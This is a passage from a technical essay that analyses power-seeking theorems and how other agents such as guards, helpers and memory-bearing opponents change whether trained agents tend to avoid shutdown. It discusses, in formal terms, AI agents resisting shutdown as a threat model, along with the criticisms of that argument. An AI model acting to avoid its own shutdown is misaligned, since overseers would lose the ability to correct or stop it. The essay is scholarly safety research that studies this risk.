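Suppose the agent now faces a new situation in which one action shuts it down and it cannot reach any state from its training. The rewards in these new states had no effect on its behaviour in training, so swapping them turns a goal that fits the training into another that also fits. Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could revisit repeatedly. In their model, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. If the expected discounted number of visits to the other state is greater than one, a goal that favoured shutdown before the swap will favour avoiding it afterwards. With $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, excluding any that are indifferent.

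If room A in the fork were a shutdown state of this kind, rooms B and C would each provide $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ discounted visits. Then $n = 2$, and at least two thirds of the goals would favour going right. Giving the shutdown reward only once already biases the comparison against shutdown. In the model of Turner and colleagues, by contrast, an agent in a final state keeps collecting that state's reward.

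| Premise | Retargetable decision-makers | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Finite states and actions | Not needed for the counting theorem | Kept |
| Full observability | Dropped | Kept |
| Kernel constant over time | Not in the theorem, kept in the examples | Kept |
| Rewards on states | Any parameter that can be permuted | Kept, with no negative rewards |
| Optimal play | Dropped | Kept, for the learned goal |
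| A copy | Replaced by retargetability | Replaced by states the agent can revisit |
| Kernel unaffected by the reward | Not in the theorem, kept in the examples | Kept |

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training gives the agent a goal, that this goal is drawn uniformly at random from the goals consistent with its training, and that the discount rate is high.

### Criticisms

Writers on AI risk still cite these results. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override as a cost to AI systems, cites them as proof of power-seeking in the settings where proof is currently possible. It adds that the theorem applies to most reward functions, not all, and that nobody knows whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost.

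In May 2023, Turner added a note to one of his essays extending the theorems, calling the essay correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it treated reward functions as goals and real policies as optimal. In practice, reward mainly serves to adjust a network during training, and the network need not end up pursuing it.

The work on retargetability answers half of this objection because it doesn't require optimal play, and Turner's note recommends it as more realistic. The other half remains, because the result applies to real systems only if changing the reward in training changes what the trained agent pursues, and Turner and Tadepalli only speculate that it does.

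The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the counting. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) complained that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, when what matters is which reward functions those people will choose. He argued that the theorems show at most that some judgement is necessary. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) extends the objection, using himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Permuting these values produces a man who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that man. Listing more crimes he might commit adds permutations without making him more likely to commit one.

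Turner and colleagues grant part of this. They write that we do have prior information, because designers try to specify good rewards, though they think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar give a fuller answer by counting only goals that survive training, but they still draw at random from those goals, a step Thorstad rejects. Without evidence on how training selects among the goals that fit, a result that holds for two thirds of them doesn't establish a two-thirds chance that the trained agent has one of those goals.

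Thorstad also argues against counting with a thought experiment in which the shutdown state is replaced by "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander for ever but can't leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything else, and by the theorem most reward functions favour going in. Similarly, if room A in the fork is divided into three alcoves that the agent can choose between, left becomes optimal in the long run with probability 3/5. Either designers can remove the danger this easily, or a sophisticated agent would see that the alcoves are much alike and value them alike. In the second case, we can infer little from the number of states about what the agent will do.

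When every state gets its own reward, the result depends on how finely the modeller divides the world, and I don't think the theorems deal with this well. Turner and Tadepalli's treatment of *Montezuma's Revenge* suggests a partial remedy. They also consider rewards for the items the player holds, such as keys and swords, instead of a separate reward for each screen. Alcoves with the same contents then get the same reward, so adding more of them changes nothing, though the modeller still has to decide which features count.

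Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that the theorems assume too much about goals and environments to support a general claim, but he thinks the underlying idea is sound. He works with finite decision trees and allows any utility function over final outcomes, so utility need not be a sum of rewards at each step. In this framework, power is useful for most goals. But the result predicts nothing when neither of two options gives more power than the other, which is often the case. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The trees treat everything the agent doesn't choose as a chance event with a fixed probability, so they represent other people much as an induced MDP does.

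Even if the counting is sound, showing that agents tend to avoid shutdown doesn't show that they would disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the theorems support only the claim that agents keep their options open, which an agent could do to save whales or drink green tea. Turner and colleagues state that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Thorstad also cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. The theorems can't settle this, since a one-player MDP contains no other agents whose POWER could rise or fall.

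## Determinism: what random behaviour by others does

In the fork, a guard who jails the agent with probability $q$ makes transitions in the induced MDP random, even though each combination of the two players' actions has only one result. The same happens in any deterministic game when another player chooses actions at random. The agent can treat those choices as chance events, and Garrido-Merchán accordingly matches the "chance node" of game theory with the transition kernel of an MDP.

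Players often have to choose at random to be in equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Whichever coins they show, the loser would gain by switching, so in the only equilibrium each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

The guard may be in this position himself. Suppose he can watch only one exit at a time and jails the agent if it picks that one, and suppose the agent likes rooms B and C equally and dislikes jail. He wants to match the agent's choice and the agent wants to avoid a match, so he should watch each exit half the time. Either exit then leads to jail with probability 1/2, which gives the same induced MDP as $q = 1/2$. (An agent that preferred room B would give him a reason to change these odds, but the theorems need his policy to stay the same whatever the agent wants.)

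### Why the copy disappears

The power-seeking theorems permit random transitions. Turner and colleagues introduce recurrent state distributions for this reason, as a generalisation of the loops in which an agent can end up when nothing is random. What remains to check is the copy condition, that the options on one side include a relabelled version of those on the other. With the guard at the hub, the agent can achieve three long-run distributions from the start:

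| | A | B | C | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Right, then B** | 0 | $1-q$ | 0 | $q$ |
| **Right, then C** | 0 | 0 | $1-q$ | $q$ |

Relabelling the states moves the numbers in a row to other columns but can't change them. The row for left has a single 1. If $q$ is strictly between 0 and 1, each row for right has two fractions instead, so no relabelling turns one into the other and the copy no longer exists. Adding a lobby on the left, which would make Proposition 6.9 apply to the unguarded fork, wouldn't restore the copy here, because going left would still lead to room A with certainty.

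The copy exists at both extremes, where the guard is completely predictable, so the theorem still applies. At $q = 0$, swapping A with B provides the copy. At $q = 1$, both exits lead to jail for certain, and swapping A with Z provides it.

The usual examples give little sense of this problem. In Thorstad's restatement of the model, each act in a given state leads to exactly one next state. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* assumes in its Pac-Man example that the agent can bring about each outcome with probability 1.

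### What happens to the tendency

The copy condition is sufficient for the theorem's conclusion, but it isn't necessary, so right could still be optimal for most reward functions without it. Take an agent that cares about its long-run average reward, and draw the reward of each state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Right is better if

$$R(A) < q\,R(Z) + (1-q)\max\bigl(R(B), R(C)\bigr).$$

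A uniform reward falls below a number $x$ between 0 and 1 with probability $x$, so the probability that right is better is the average of the right-hand side:

$$q \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-q)\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{q}{6}.$$

At $q = 1/2$ this is 7/12 (about 0.58), compared with 0.67 when there is no guard. It falls to 1/2 only if the guard jails the agent every time. The hub's POWER is given by the same expression, so it exceeds room A's POWER of 1/2 for every $q$ below 1.

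The tendency barely changes because this distribution makes the jail as good, on average, as any single room. An agent that is caught loses only the choice between two rooms. It loses much more under a reward function that makes the jail terrible, and the theorem's guarantee covers those reward functions too.

The earlier orbit of 30 arrangements, with four rewards of 1, one of 0.9 and one of −100, shows the effect. Without a guard, the count was 10 for right, 2 for left and 18 ties. With $q = 1/2$ it is

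| Reward in room A | Arrangements | Right is better | Left is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | 30 | 9 | 11 | 10 |

Nine arrangements have moved to the left's column, and in all of them the jail has one of the two unusual rewards. In one, room A has 0.9 and the jail has −100. An agent that goes right can reach a room worth 1 but has an even chance of jail, so going right is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-100) = -49.5$. The other eight used to be ties, in which room A and at least one of B and C had a reward of 1. The jail has −100 in four of these and 0.9 in the other four. Even a jail reward of 0.9 breaks the tie, because it lowers the value of going right from 1 to 0.95.

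Left is now optimal for more reward functions in this orbit than right is, so right is no longer optimal for "most" reward functions. The count is the same for POWER at any discount rate, because the hub's POWER under a single reward function is what the agent can get after leaving the hub.

Making the guard less active doesn't restore the guarantee. With these rewards, the count stays at 9 to 11 for every $q$ between about 0.001 and 1. Below that, the arrangement with 0.9 in room A and −100 in the jail favours right again, but a larger penalty makes it favour left. If the penalty is $-M$, going right in that arrangement is worth $1 - q(1+M)$, which is below 0.9 whenever $M$ is at least $0.1/q$. If the guard jails the agent one time in a million, a penalty of −100,000 is enough. So for every $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, some orbit favours left.

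With a randomising guard, left isn't optimal for most reward functions either, in the formal sense. As Turner and colleagues point out, a distribution that draws every state's reward independently from the same source doesn't change when the states are shuffled, so its orbit has only one member. The uniform distribution is one example, and it favours right.

The theorem about retargetable decision-makers doesn't help either, because an optimal agent facing the guard is not retargetable from left to right. If it were, no orbit could favour left, and at least one does. For agents that use expected utility in other ways, such as by accepting any option above a threshold, Turner and Tadepalli still require one set of lotteries to contain copies of the other. They remark that in a random version of *Montezuma's Revenge* the agent would choose among probability distributions over final screens,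 and that the analysis would proceed similarly. That would require the distributions to match under relabelling, and having many more screens outside the first room wouldn't be enough.

### Even-handed randomness

The problem arises when randomness affects only one branch. Suppose a second guard stands on the way to room A and also jails the agent with probability $q$. The row for left then puts probability $1-q$ on A and $q$ on Z. Swapping A with B now turns this row into the row for "right, then B" and leaves the jail unchanged, so the copy exists again and Theorem 6.13 applies.

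The comparison also returns to what it was without guards. Left is worth $(1-q)R(A) + qR(Z)$ and right is worth $(1-q)\max(R(B), R(C)) + qR(Z)$. The jail adds the same amount to both, so for any $q$ below 1 each reward function ranks the two sides as before, and the count is again 10 to 2 with 18 ties. If the left branch has its own jail, the relabelling swaps the two jails as well, and the guarantee still holds. If the left branch has a lobby and the guards act when the agent leaves the lobby or the hub, Proposition 6.9 also applies, so the result holds at every discount rate.

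Randomness of this kind is plausible in an environment with a regular layout. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can move between three similar rooms. Its possible long-run distributions divide into three matching sets, one for each room. The sets would still match if a hazard struck equally often in every room.

But the match has to be exact. Suppose the left guard jails the agent 49 per cent of the time and the right guard 50 per cent. In the orbit above, left again wins 11 arrangements and right wins 9, as if the left had no guard. The difference of one percentage point breaks the eight ties. Because the jail's reward is −100, that difference changes the expected reward by about 1, which outweighs the difference between a room worth 0.9 and a room worth 1.

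Changing the left guard's probability from $q$ to $p$ changes the value of going left by $(q-p)(R(A)-R(Z))$, which is at most the gap between the probabilities times the range of the rewards. A reward function that favours one side by more than this still favours it after the change. This suggests that an approximate theorem about near-copies could hold for reward functions with a clear preference and a limited range, but not for all reward functions.

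### States in which an agent can stay put

Corollary 6.14, the basis for the claim about shutdown, requires at least two states that the agent can be certain of reaching and can then stay in forever. In the unguarded fork, rooms A, B and C all qualify. With the randomising guard, the agent can still stay in room B once it gets there, but it can no longer be sure of getting there. Only room A still qualifies, so if room A stands for shutdown, the corollary gives no reason to expect the agent to avoid it.

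One unguarded alternative, such as a third door at the start that always leads to a room D, would be enough to restore the corollary. If a reward function makes A strictly the best place to end up, swapping the rewards of A and D makes D better than A, whatever the guard does at the hub. So for most reward functions, the agent would end up somewhere other than A. Randomness elsewhere doesn't affect this argument, but the conclusion is weaker because the agent may avoid A by going to D, without ever trying to get past the guard.

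Another agent can also remove resting places by moving around. Turner and colleagues mention a robot that idles in the centre of a room as an example of an agent staying in one state. If a person in the room wanders at random between the window and the door, the state has to record both positions, so it keeps changing even if the robot stays still. In the long run, an idle robot spends half its time in "robot in centre, person at window" and half in "robot in centre, person at door", and can't stay in either.

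The more general Theorem 6.13 can still apply if the person's movement doesn't depend on where the robot is. Idling in the corner then gives the same half-and-half split between the person's two positions as idling in the centre. A relabelling that swaps "centre" with "corner" for both of those positions turns one idling distribution into the other.

For shutdown, the result depends on how the modeller represents the switched-off robot, even though the robot and the room are the same. If "off" is a single state, a switched-off robot is in that state with certainty, while the outcomes of anything an active robot does are spread over the person's positions. Neither the corollary nor the theorem then shows that the robot tends to avoid shutdown. If the model keeps track of the person after shutdown, with separate states for "off, person at window" and "off, person at door", being off matches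 idling in the centre, and the theorem applies again.

The Pac-Man example has a similar weakness. Turner and colleagues treat each final screen of the game as a separate end state and argue that a player who avoids the nearest ghost can still reach thousands of other end states. If the ghosts moved at random, the player might not be able to guarantee any particular final screen except the one reached by dying immediately.

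### From every orbit to a chosen distribution

Without the copy, whether agents tend to go right depends on the distribution over reward functions. They do for every $q$ below 1 under the uniform distribution, but not under other distributions that are symmetric across the states.

Suppose each state's loss is drawn independently from the same distribution, which is so wide that the larger of any two losses is far greater than the smaller. An agent that goes right risks the jail's loss and otherwise takes the smaller of the losses in B and C. The larger of those two amounts determines how bad going right is, so right is better only if room A's loss exceeds both the jail's loss and the smaller of B's and C's. Of the 24 possible orders of the four losses, room A's is the largest in six and second to B's or C's in another four. Right is therefore better with probability 10/24, or 5/12, so the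 agent should usually go left.

If the states instead carry equally widely spread prizes, going right is better unless room A has the largest of the four prizes, so right is better with probability 3/4. The guard now makes going right more attractive, because the jail is one more place that might hold a huge prize.

| Rewards, independent across states | No guard | Guard with $q = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|
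| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 2/3 | 7/12 |
| Very widely spread losses | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| Very widely spread prizes | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The shape of the distribution makes no difference without a guard, because only the ranking of the three rooms matters. When there is a guard, the agent has to weigh a gamble, so the answer depends on how bad the bad states are compared with how good the good ones are. Someone who expects an AI system to avoid shutdown even at the risk of a clash with people would have to say which of these cases its goals resemble.

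Losing the guarantee would matter little to Thorstad, who already rejects counting over permutations and thinks the argument always needed a realistic distribution of goals. But the count over orbits had one advantage, because people who disagreed about that distribution could all accept the result. A randomising guard removes this advantage unless his randomness is even-handed.

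## Symmetry: when others treat similar states differently

If the guard never randomises, the fork's induced MDP is deterministic, so chance can't break the copy that the power-seeking theorems need. But the guard can still break it by treating two identical rooms differently. Whether one branch contains a copy of another therefore depends on how the people in the building behave as well as on the floor plan.

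### The matching condition

*Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications* (Zinkevich and Balch, 2001) defines similar states recursively. As *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2025) summarises the definition, actions are symmetric when their outcomes are symmetric, and states are symmetric when their actions are symmetric. When there are other players, the other players' actions must be matched too.

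Let $\phi$ be a relabelling of the states. For each state $s$, let $\alpha_s$ match each of the agent's actions in $s$ with one of its actions in $\phi(s)$, and let $\beta_s$ pair the others' combinations of actions in $s$ one to one with those in $\phi(s)$. The matching condition has two parts. The game must work the same way in matched states, whatever the others do:

$$T(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \alpha_s(a_i), \beta_s(a_{-i})) = T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

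The others must also act alike in matched states:

$$p(\beta_s(a_{-i}) \mid \phi(s)) = p(a_{-i} \mid s).$$

If both parts hold, $\phi$ is a symmetry of the induced MDP. To prove it, write out the averaging formula for the matched state, with $b$ running over the others' combinations there, and then substitute $b = \beta_s(a_{-i})$:

$$\begin{aligned}
T_i(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \alpha_s(a_i)) &= \sum_{b} p(b \mid \phi(s))\, T(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \alpha_s(a_i), b) \\
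&= \sum_{a_{-i}} p(\beta_s(a_{-i}) \mid \phi(s))\, T(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \alpha_s(a_i), \beta_s(a_{-i})) \\
&= \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_{-i} \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) = T_i(s' \mid s, a_i).
\end{aligned}$$

The substitution is valid because $\beta_s$ is one to one, so the second sum has the same terms as the first in a different order. The third line uses both parts of the condition.

The theorems require only a partial symmetry. Suppose $\phi$ keeps the start fixed and swaps the states beyond "left" with some of the states beyond "right". If the condition holds for the action "left" and for everything the agent can do after it, then any plan on the left has a relabelled version that the agent can carry out on the right, so the options on the right contain a copy of those on the left. The right may also have actions with no counterpart on the left, since $\alpha_s$ doesn't have to use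 every action available there.

The fork's hub shows why both parts matter. Swapping room B with room C, "pick B" with "pick C", and "close B" with "close C" leaves the table of outcomes at the hub unchanged, so the game itself treats B and C alike. A guard who always closes exit B fails the second part, which would require him to close C just as often. In the MDP he induces, the agent can reach C but not B.

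The pairing $\beta_s$ may also match one player's action with another player's. *Equivariant Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems* (2026) describes roadside units that aim radio beams at cars around a crossroads. If all the cars' positions rotate by 90 degrees, one unit's best action becomes a rotated version of its neighbour's previous best action. Similarly, in a building with one guard on each of two branches, swapping the branches also swaps the guards, so the guards must follow matching policies.

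In *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang and Lawry (2026) also distinguish a symmetry of the game, which concerns every policy the players could adopt, from the property that one chosen policy respects it. They use the same kind of substitution to prove that a relabelling which preserves transitions, observations and rewards also preserves the value of every policy. The matching condition leaves out the agent's rewards because the power-seeking theorems permute them.

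### Sufficient but not necessary

An induced MDP can have a symmetry that the game lacks, because a symmetry of the game must hold for every action the other agents could take, including those they never use. If the guard always jails the agent, swapping A with Z makes the two branches match in the induced MDP, even though the same swap would fail if he stood aside.

Two differences can also cancel out. Suppose a faulty latch on the way to room A drops the agent into jail half the time, while the hub has no such fault but has a guard who jails the agent half the time. The averaged probabilities are then symmetric, even though neither the building nor the guarding is.

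Wang and Lawry construct a subtler case, a two-stage game in which swapping the players changes some transition probabilities but not the value of any policy. The values stay the same because the altered transitions give the same expected reward and the same distribution of observations. This wouldn't be enough to make a power-seeking theorem hold, because it depends on particular rewards and would generally fail once they were permuted, whereas the latch and the guard match whatever the rewards are.

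### Why other players tend to break the match

Turner and colleagues expect their main theorem to apply widely because many environments are spatially regular, with one part resembling another. But people in a regular building may still care about some rooms more than others. If two basement rooms have the same shape but only one contains a safe, a guard has a reason to watch that one.

In the fork, suppose the guard wants to keep the agent out of room B and would rather not use the jail. Always closing exit B achieves both, whatever the agent does. Standing aside fails if the agent picks B, and closing exit C always sends it to B. His only reliable policy therefore treats two physically identical rooms differently. He can choose this policy without knowing the agent's goal because it follows from his own.

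A guard who doesn't care which room the agent enters has no such reason, but he may still favour one exit out of habit. Results on symmetric equilibria show that even-handed play is possible, but they don't show that players will adopt it. *DelAC* (2026) proves that games between interchangeable players arranged in teams always have a Nash equilibrium with the same symmetry. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding an equilibrium that respects given symmetries is, for general games, as hard as computing a Brouwer fixed point, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. It also gives efficient methods for two players with opposed interests.

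Even if the other agent treats similar states alike, the theorems may not apply. A guard who can watch only one exit at a time may have to pick it at random to treat B and C alike, and as the last section explained, that random choice destroys the copy of room A.

### Counting rooms after the others have acted

The effect of predictable players on the agent is easy to calculate if the agent maximises its long-run average reward and the states' rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each final state the agent can reach is then equally likely to be the best, so the chance that going right is optimal is the share of those states on the right.

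Now there is also a helper, who controls two locked rooms, E and F, beside room A. If the helper unlocks them, an agent that goes left can stay in A or move permanently to E or F.

| Others' policies | Left can end in | Right can end in | Chance that right is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard stands aside | A | B, C | 2/3 |
| Guard always jails | A | Z | 1/2 |
| Guard always closes exit B | A | C | 1/2 |
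| Guard jails the agent only if it picks B | A | C, Z | 2/3 |
| Helper unlocks E and F, guard stands aside | A, E, F | B, C | 2/5 |
| Helper unlocks E and F, guard closes exit B | A, E, F | C | 1/4 |

Always jailing the agent and always closing exit B both leave one outcome on the right, so they have the same effect on the count. With uniform rewards, the hub's POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2, which equals room A's. Theorem 6.13 still applies, but now in both directions, because each side contains a copy of the other. Of the 30 arrangements in the earlier orbit, 9 favour right, 9 favour left and 12 are ties.

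If room A represents shutdown, closing one exit is therefore enough to remove the tendency to avoid shutdown. The corollary about shutdown still holds, because "most" allows an even split. But Turner and colleagues rule out the reverse, that most reward functions favour staying in the given state, only when the agent could stay in a third state. With exit B closed, the agent can stay only in A or C, so that condition is not met.

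The guard who jails the agent only if it picks B leaves the chance at 2/3, because he replaces one outcome with another and a jail counts the same as a room here. His policy breaks the symmetry between B and C, but the theorem still favours right because room C provides a copy of room A. Breaking one symmetry doesn't matter if another provides the copy the theorem needs.

With the helper, left is optimal with probability 3/5. Swapping A with B and E with C turns the options on the right into a subset of those on the left, with F left unmatched, so by Theorem 6.13 it is optimal for most reward functions to end up on the left. If the guard also closes exit B, the result on retargetable decision-makers gives a stronger majority. The top reward can move from C to any of three rooms, so in every orbit left is better than right for at least three times as many reward functions as right is better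 than left.

The theorem therefore holds in every row of the table, but it favours the branch with more options after the others have acted. Counting only the doors open at the start gives one room on the left and two on the right, which wrongly suggests that right is more likely to be optimal. The same mistake is possible without a helper. If there are two open rooms on the left and ten on the right, and a guard closes nine of the ten, left is optimal with probability 2/3.

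Thorstad's Dreamland replaces shutdown with a large network of states, which reverses the majority in the same way. Opening doors on the safer side is a similar fix, but the people involved have to maintain it, and it works only if the agent cares about the differences between the rooms.

### Symmetry between players

In much of the recent work on symmetric Markov games, the symmetry swaps players instead of states. In *Kant-Q* (2026), for example, a Markov game is symmetric if the players' roles in the reward function are interchangeable at every state. All players then expect the same reward whenever they all choose the same action. Symmetry between players doesn't determine whether room B resembles room C, since two identical robots could share a building in which no two rooms are alike.

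Symmetric rewards don't guarantee that the players have equal prospects. Ablin and Cohen give a two-step game with directly opposed interests in which the payoffs at every state are symmetric, but the next state depends on which player took which action. One pair of policies earns the first player 1. If the game were symmetric, exchanging the policies would earn that player −1, but it earns 0 because the exchange leads to a different state. They note that some earlier definitions excluded such cases by assuming that swapping the players' actions never changes the dynamics. The power-seeking theorems are about the dynamics, so symmetric payoffs alone don't help.

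### Almost similar branches

Exact matches break easily when people are involved, and Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets of recurrent state distributions to future work. An approximate version of their swap argument works, but its scope is limited.

Suppose that for every long-run distribution on the left, some distribution on the right is within $\eta$ of the relabelled left distribution, where $\eta$ is the share of time that must be moved between states to make the two identical. Let $r$ be the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. Replacing an exact match with a near match changes the average reward by at most $\eta r$, and the swap argument uses the match twice. So if a reward function $R$ favours left by more than $2\eta r$ per step, its partner $\phi R$ favours right. Every orbit therefore contains at least as many reward functions that favour right as reward functions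 that favour left by more than $2\eta r$ per step.

If a guard jails the agent one time in a hundred, $\eta$ is 0.01. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, only reward functions that favour left by 0.02 or less can lack a partner, and these make up about 2 per cent of uniformly drawn ones. If one state has a reward of −100 and the others are close to 1, that threshold rises to about 2, which is larger than any margin by which left wins in the orbit of 30. The result then guarantees nothing for that orbit, which is correct because left wins it by 11 to 9.

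It would be convenient to judge similarity from the transition kernel, one step at a time. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, show how far a small difference there can spread. They compare an environment with a version made symmetric by averaging over the relabellings. If the rewards agree, never exceed $R_{\max}$ in size, and the next-state probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, the optimal action values differ by at most

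$$\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the bound is 1.8 at $\gamma = 0.9$, where no value exceeds 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is 198, which gives almost no information because no value exceeds 100.

The bound is pessimistic for a guard the agent passes once, but not for one it meets repeatedly. Suppose a guard patrols room B and at each step has a one in a thousand chance of jailing the agent permanently. The agent gets a reward of 1 per step in B and 0 in jail. At $\gamma = 0.9$, being in B is worth 9.91, compared with 10 without the guard. At $\gamma = 0.999$ it is worth about 500, compared with 1,000. For an agent that maximises average reward it is worth nothing, because the agent eventually spends all its time in jail. Changing the kernel by a thousandth has therefore completely changed the long-run distribution. Theorem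 6.13 concerns average-reward agents, so similarity has to be measured by where the agent ends up.

Work on approximate symmetry between players is more encouraging but addresses a different question. *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports experiments with 1,000 and 2,000 nearly interchangeable agents, where sharing a policy made learning 60 per cent faster in two games and over 95 per cent faster in a third. Ablin and Cohen prove that if the payoffs are within $\varepsilon$ of a symmetric game's, their learner's guarantee weakens by only about $\varepsilon$ per round. Their result allows for differences in payoffs but not in transitions, so it doesn't cover a guard who changes where the agent goes.

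If the rewards have a limited range, near-similarity can allow for small inconsistencies, such as one guard stopping people 49 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. It doesn't cover deliberate differences. If a guard reliably closes the only exit that matches room A, $\eta$ can be as large as 1, and no reward function produces a preference strong enough to exceed the margin.

When guarding is deliberate, I think spare options are a better defence of the theorem than approximate ones. Chang and colleagues train robots and simulated agents to use a symmetry only where it holds, and to learn in the ordinary way near obstacles that break it. The theorem permits something similar. Extra options on the larger side never invalidate a copy, so one can ignore every exit that a guard interferes with and look for the copy among the rest. If the right has ten exits and room A is alone on the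 left, the majority for right survives when guards interfere with nine of the ten exits in any fixed way, but it may not survive if they interfere with all ten.

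## Adding the other players' memory to the state

Suppose the office staff bring the robot cans until it has waited three steps in a row, then stop until it searches. Their behaviour depends on the robot's past as well as its battery, so their policy isn't stationary and no single average describes it. The modeller can fix this by adding to the state a count, from 0 to 3, of how many steps in a row the robot has just waited. With two battery levels, this gives eight states, and the staff's behaviour depends only on which of them the robot is in.

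### Turning memory into fixed dynamics

The construction works whenever the other players' memories have finitely many possible contents. Let $m$ stand for everything they currently remember. They choose their actions with probabilities $p(a_{-i} \mid s, m)$, and $U(m' \mid m, s, a_i, a_{-i}, s')$ is the probability that they remember $m'$ after the step. The *augmented state* is the pair $(s, m)$, and its transition kernel is

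$$T_i(s', m' \mid s, m, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_{-i} \mid s, m)\; T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\; U(m' \mid m, s, a_i, a_{-i}, s').$$

This is the earlier averaging formula, applied to a Markov game whose states are the pairs $(s, m)$. In that game the others' policies are stationary, so the results about induced MDPs carry over. The agent's best responses are the optimal policies of the new MDP, and at least one of them is deterministic and depends only on $s$ and $m$. Garrido-Merchán puts this case in the same proposition as the memoryless one. (A player whose policy changes by learning also fits, if $m$ includes all it has learned.)

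The drawback of adding the other players' memory is that it multiplies the number of states. If ten other players each have ten possible memories, there are ten billion combinations of memories for every physical state.

A common kind of finite memory holds the states and all players' actions from the last $K$ steps. Zhu and Lin prove that if all the other players use $K$-step memory, the agent has a deterministic best response that also uses $K$-step memory, and no policy that uses the whole history does better. Their augmented state is the current state plus a record of the last $K$ steps. After each step, the newest entry replaces the oldest. The next record depends only on the present one and on the current state and actions, so the process is an MDP and has a stationary, deterministic optimal policy, which is a $K$-step memory policy in the original game. If the other players' memories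 differ in length, the agent needs to remember only as many steps as the longest of them covers.

The agent doesn't need access to the other players' internal states, because it observed the same $K$ steps and can keep the same record. But the number of possible records grows quickly with $K$. Two players with two actions each have four joint actions per step, so ten steps allow more than a million records even if the physical state never changes.

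Some players have very simple memories that no fixed number $K$ of past steps can capture. A *grim trigger* player cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. The defection may be arbitrarily far in the past, but Zhu and Lin remark that a single yes-or-no flag is enough to record it. The modeller can therefore represent the same behaviour with a two-valued memory or an ever-growing record. Both give the right values and best responses, but they can lead to different conclusions about power.

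### Tit-for-tat as a two-state MDP

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In the repeated game, a *tit-for-tat* player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. An agent facing tit-for-tat is therefore in an MDP with two states, which record what tit-for-tat will do next:

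| State | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat will cooperate** | Reward 3, stay | Reward 5, move to "will defect" |
| **Tit-for-tat will defect** | Reward 0, move to "will cooperate" | Reward 1, stay |

Some deterministic stationary policy must be optimal, and there are only four. Two of them cooperate in the top row and never leave it, so from the start of the game there are three totals to compare. At $\gamma = 0.9$ they are

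- always cooperating: $3/(1-0.9) = 30$
- alternating, starting with a defection: $5/(1-0.81) \approx 26.3$
- always defecting: $5 + 0.9/(1-0.9) = 14$.

Always cooperating earns at least as much as alternating when $3/(1-\gamma) \ge 5/(1-\gamma^2)$, or $\gamma \ge 2/3$. It earns at least as much as always defecting when $\gamma \ge 1/2$, so cooperation is optimal when $\gamma \ge 2/3$. Garrido-Merchán solves the same MDP at $\gamma = 0.6$, where alternating is best and earns 7.81, compared with 7.5 for cooperating and 6.5 for defecting. Against grim trigger, cooperation is optimal when $\gamma \ge 1/2$, because an agent that has defected once can't win back the other player's cooperation.

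Leaving the memory out would give a badly wrong answer. A modeller who watched tit-for-tat play against a cooperator would see it cooperate every time. If the modeller then assumed it always cooperates, the modeller would calculate that always defecting earns 5 a step, or 50 in total, when it actually earns 14.

Memory also changes which policies are in equilibrium. Without it, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, which earns them 10 each at $\gamma = 0.9$. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, and neither gains by switching. Zhu and Lin prove that an equilibrium in $K$-step policies exists for every $K$, and that any equilibrium payoffs possible with a shorter memory remain possible with a longer one. Garrido-Merchán reviews the classic result that sufficiently patient players can reach, in equilibrium, almost any feasible payoffs above what each can guarantee alone. Knowing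 that the other players remember the past therefore does little to narrow down which policy to write into the kernel.

A fixed policy can still be strategic. Garrido-Merchán describes policies for this game that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered. These policies remember only one round, yet they force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the opponent does. An agent facing such a policy is in an ordinary MDP, but its best response leads to the outcome the other player wanted.

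### Hidden memories

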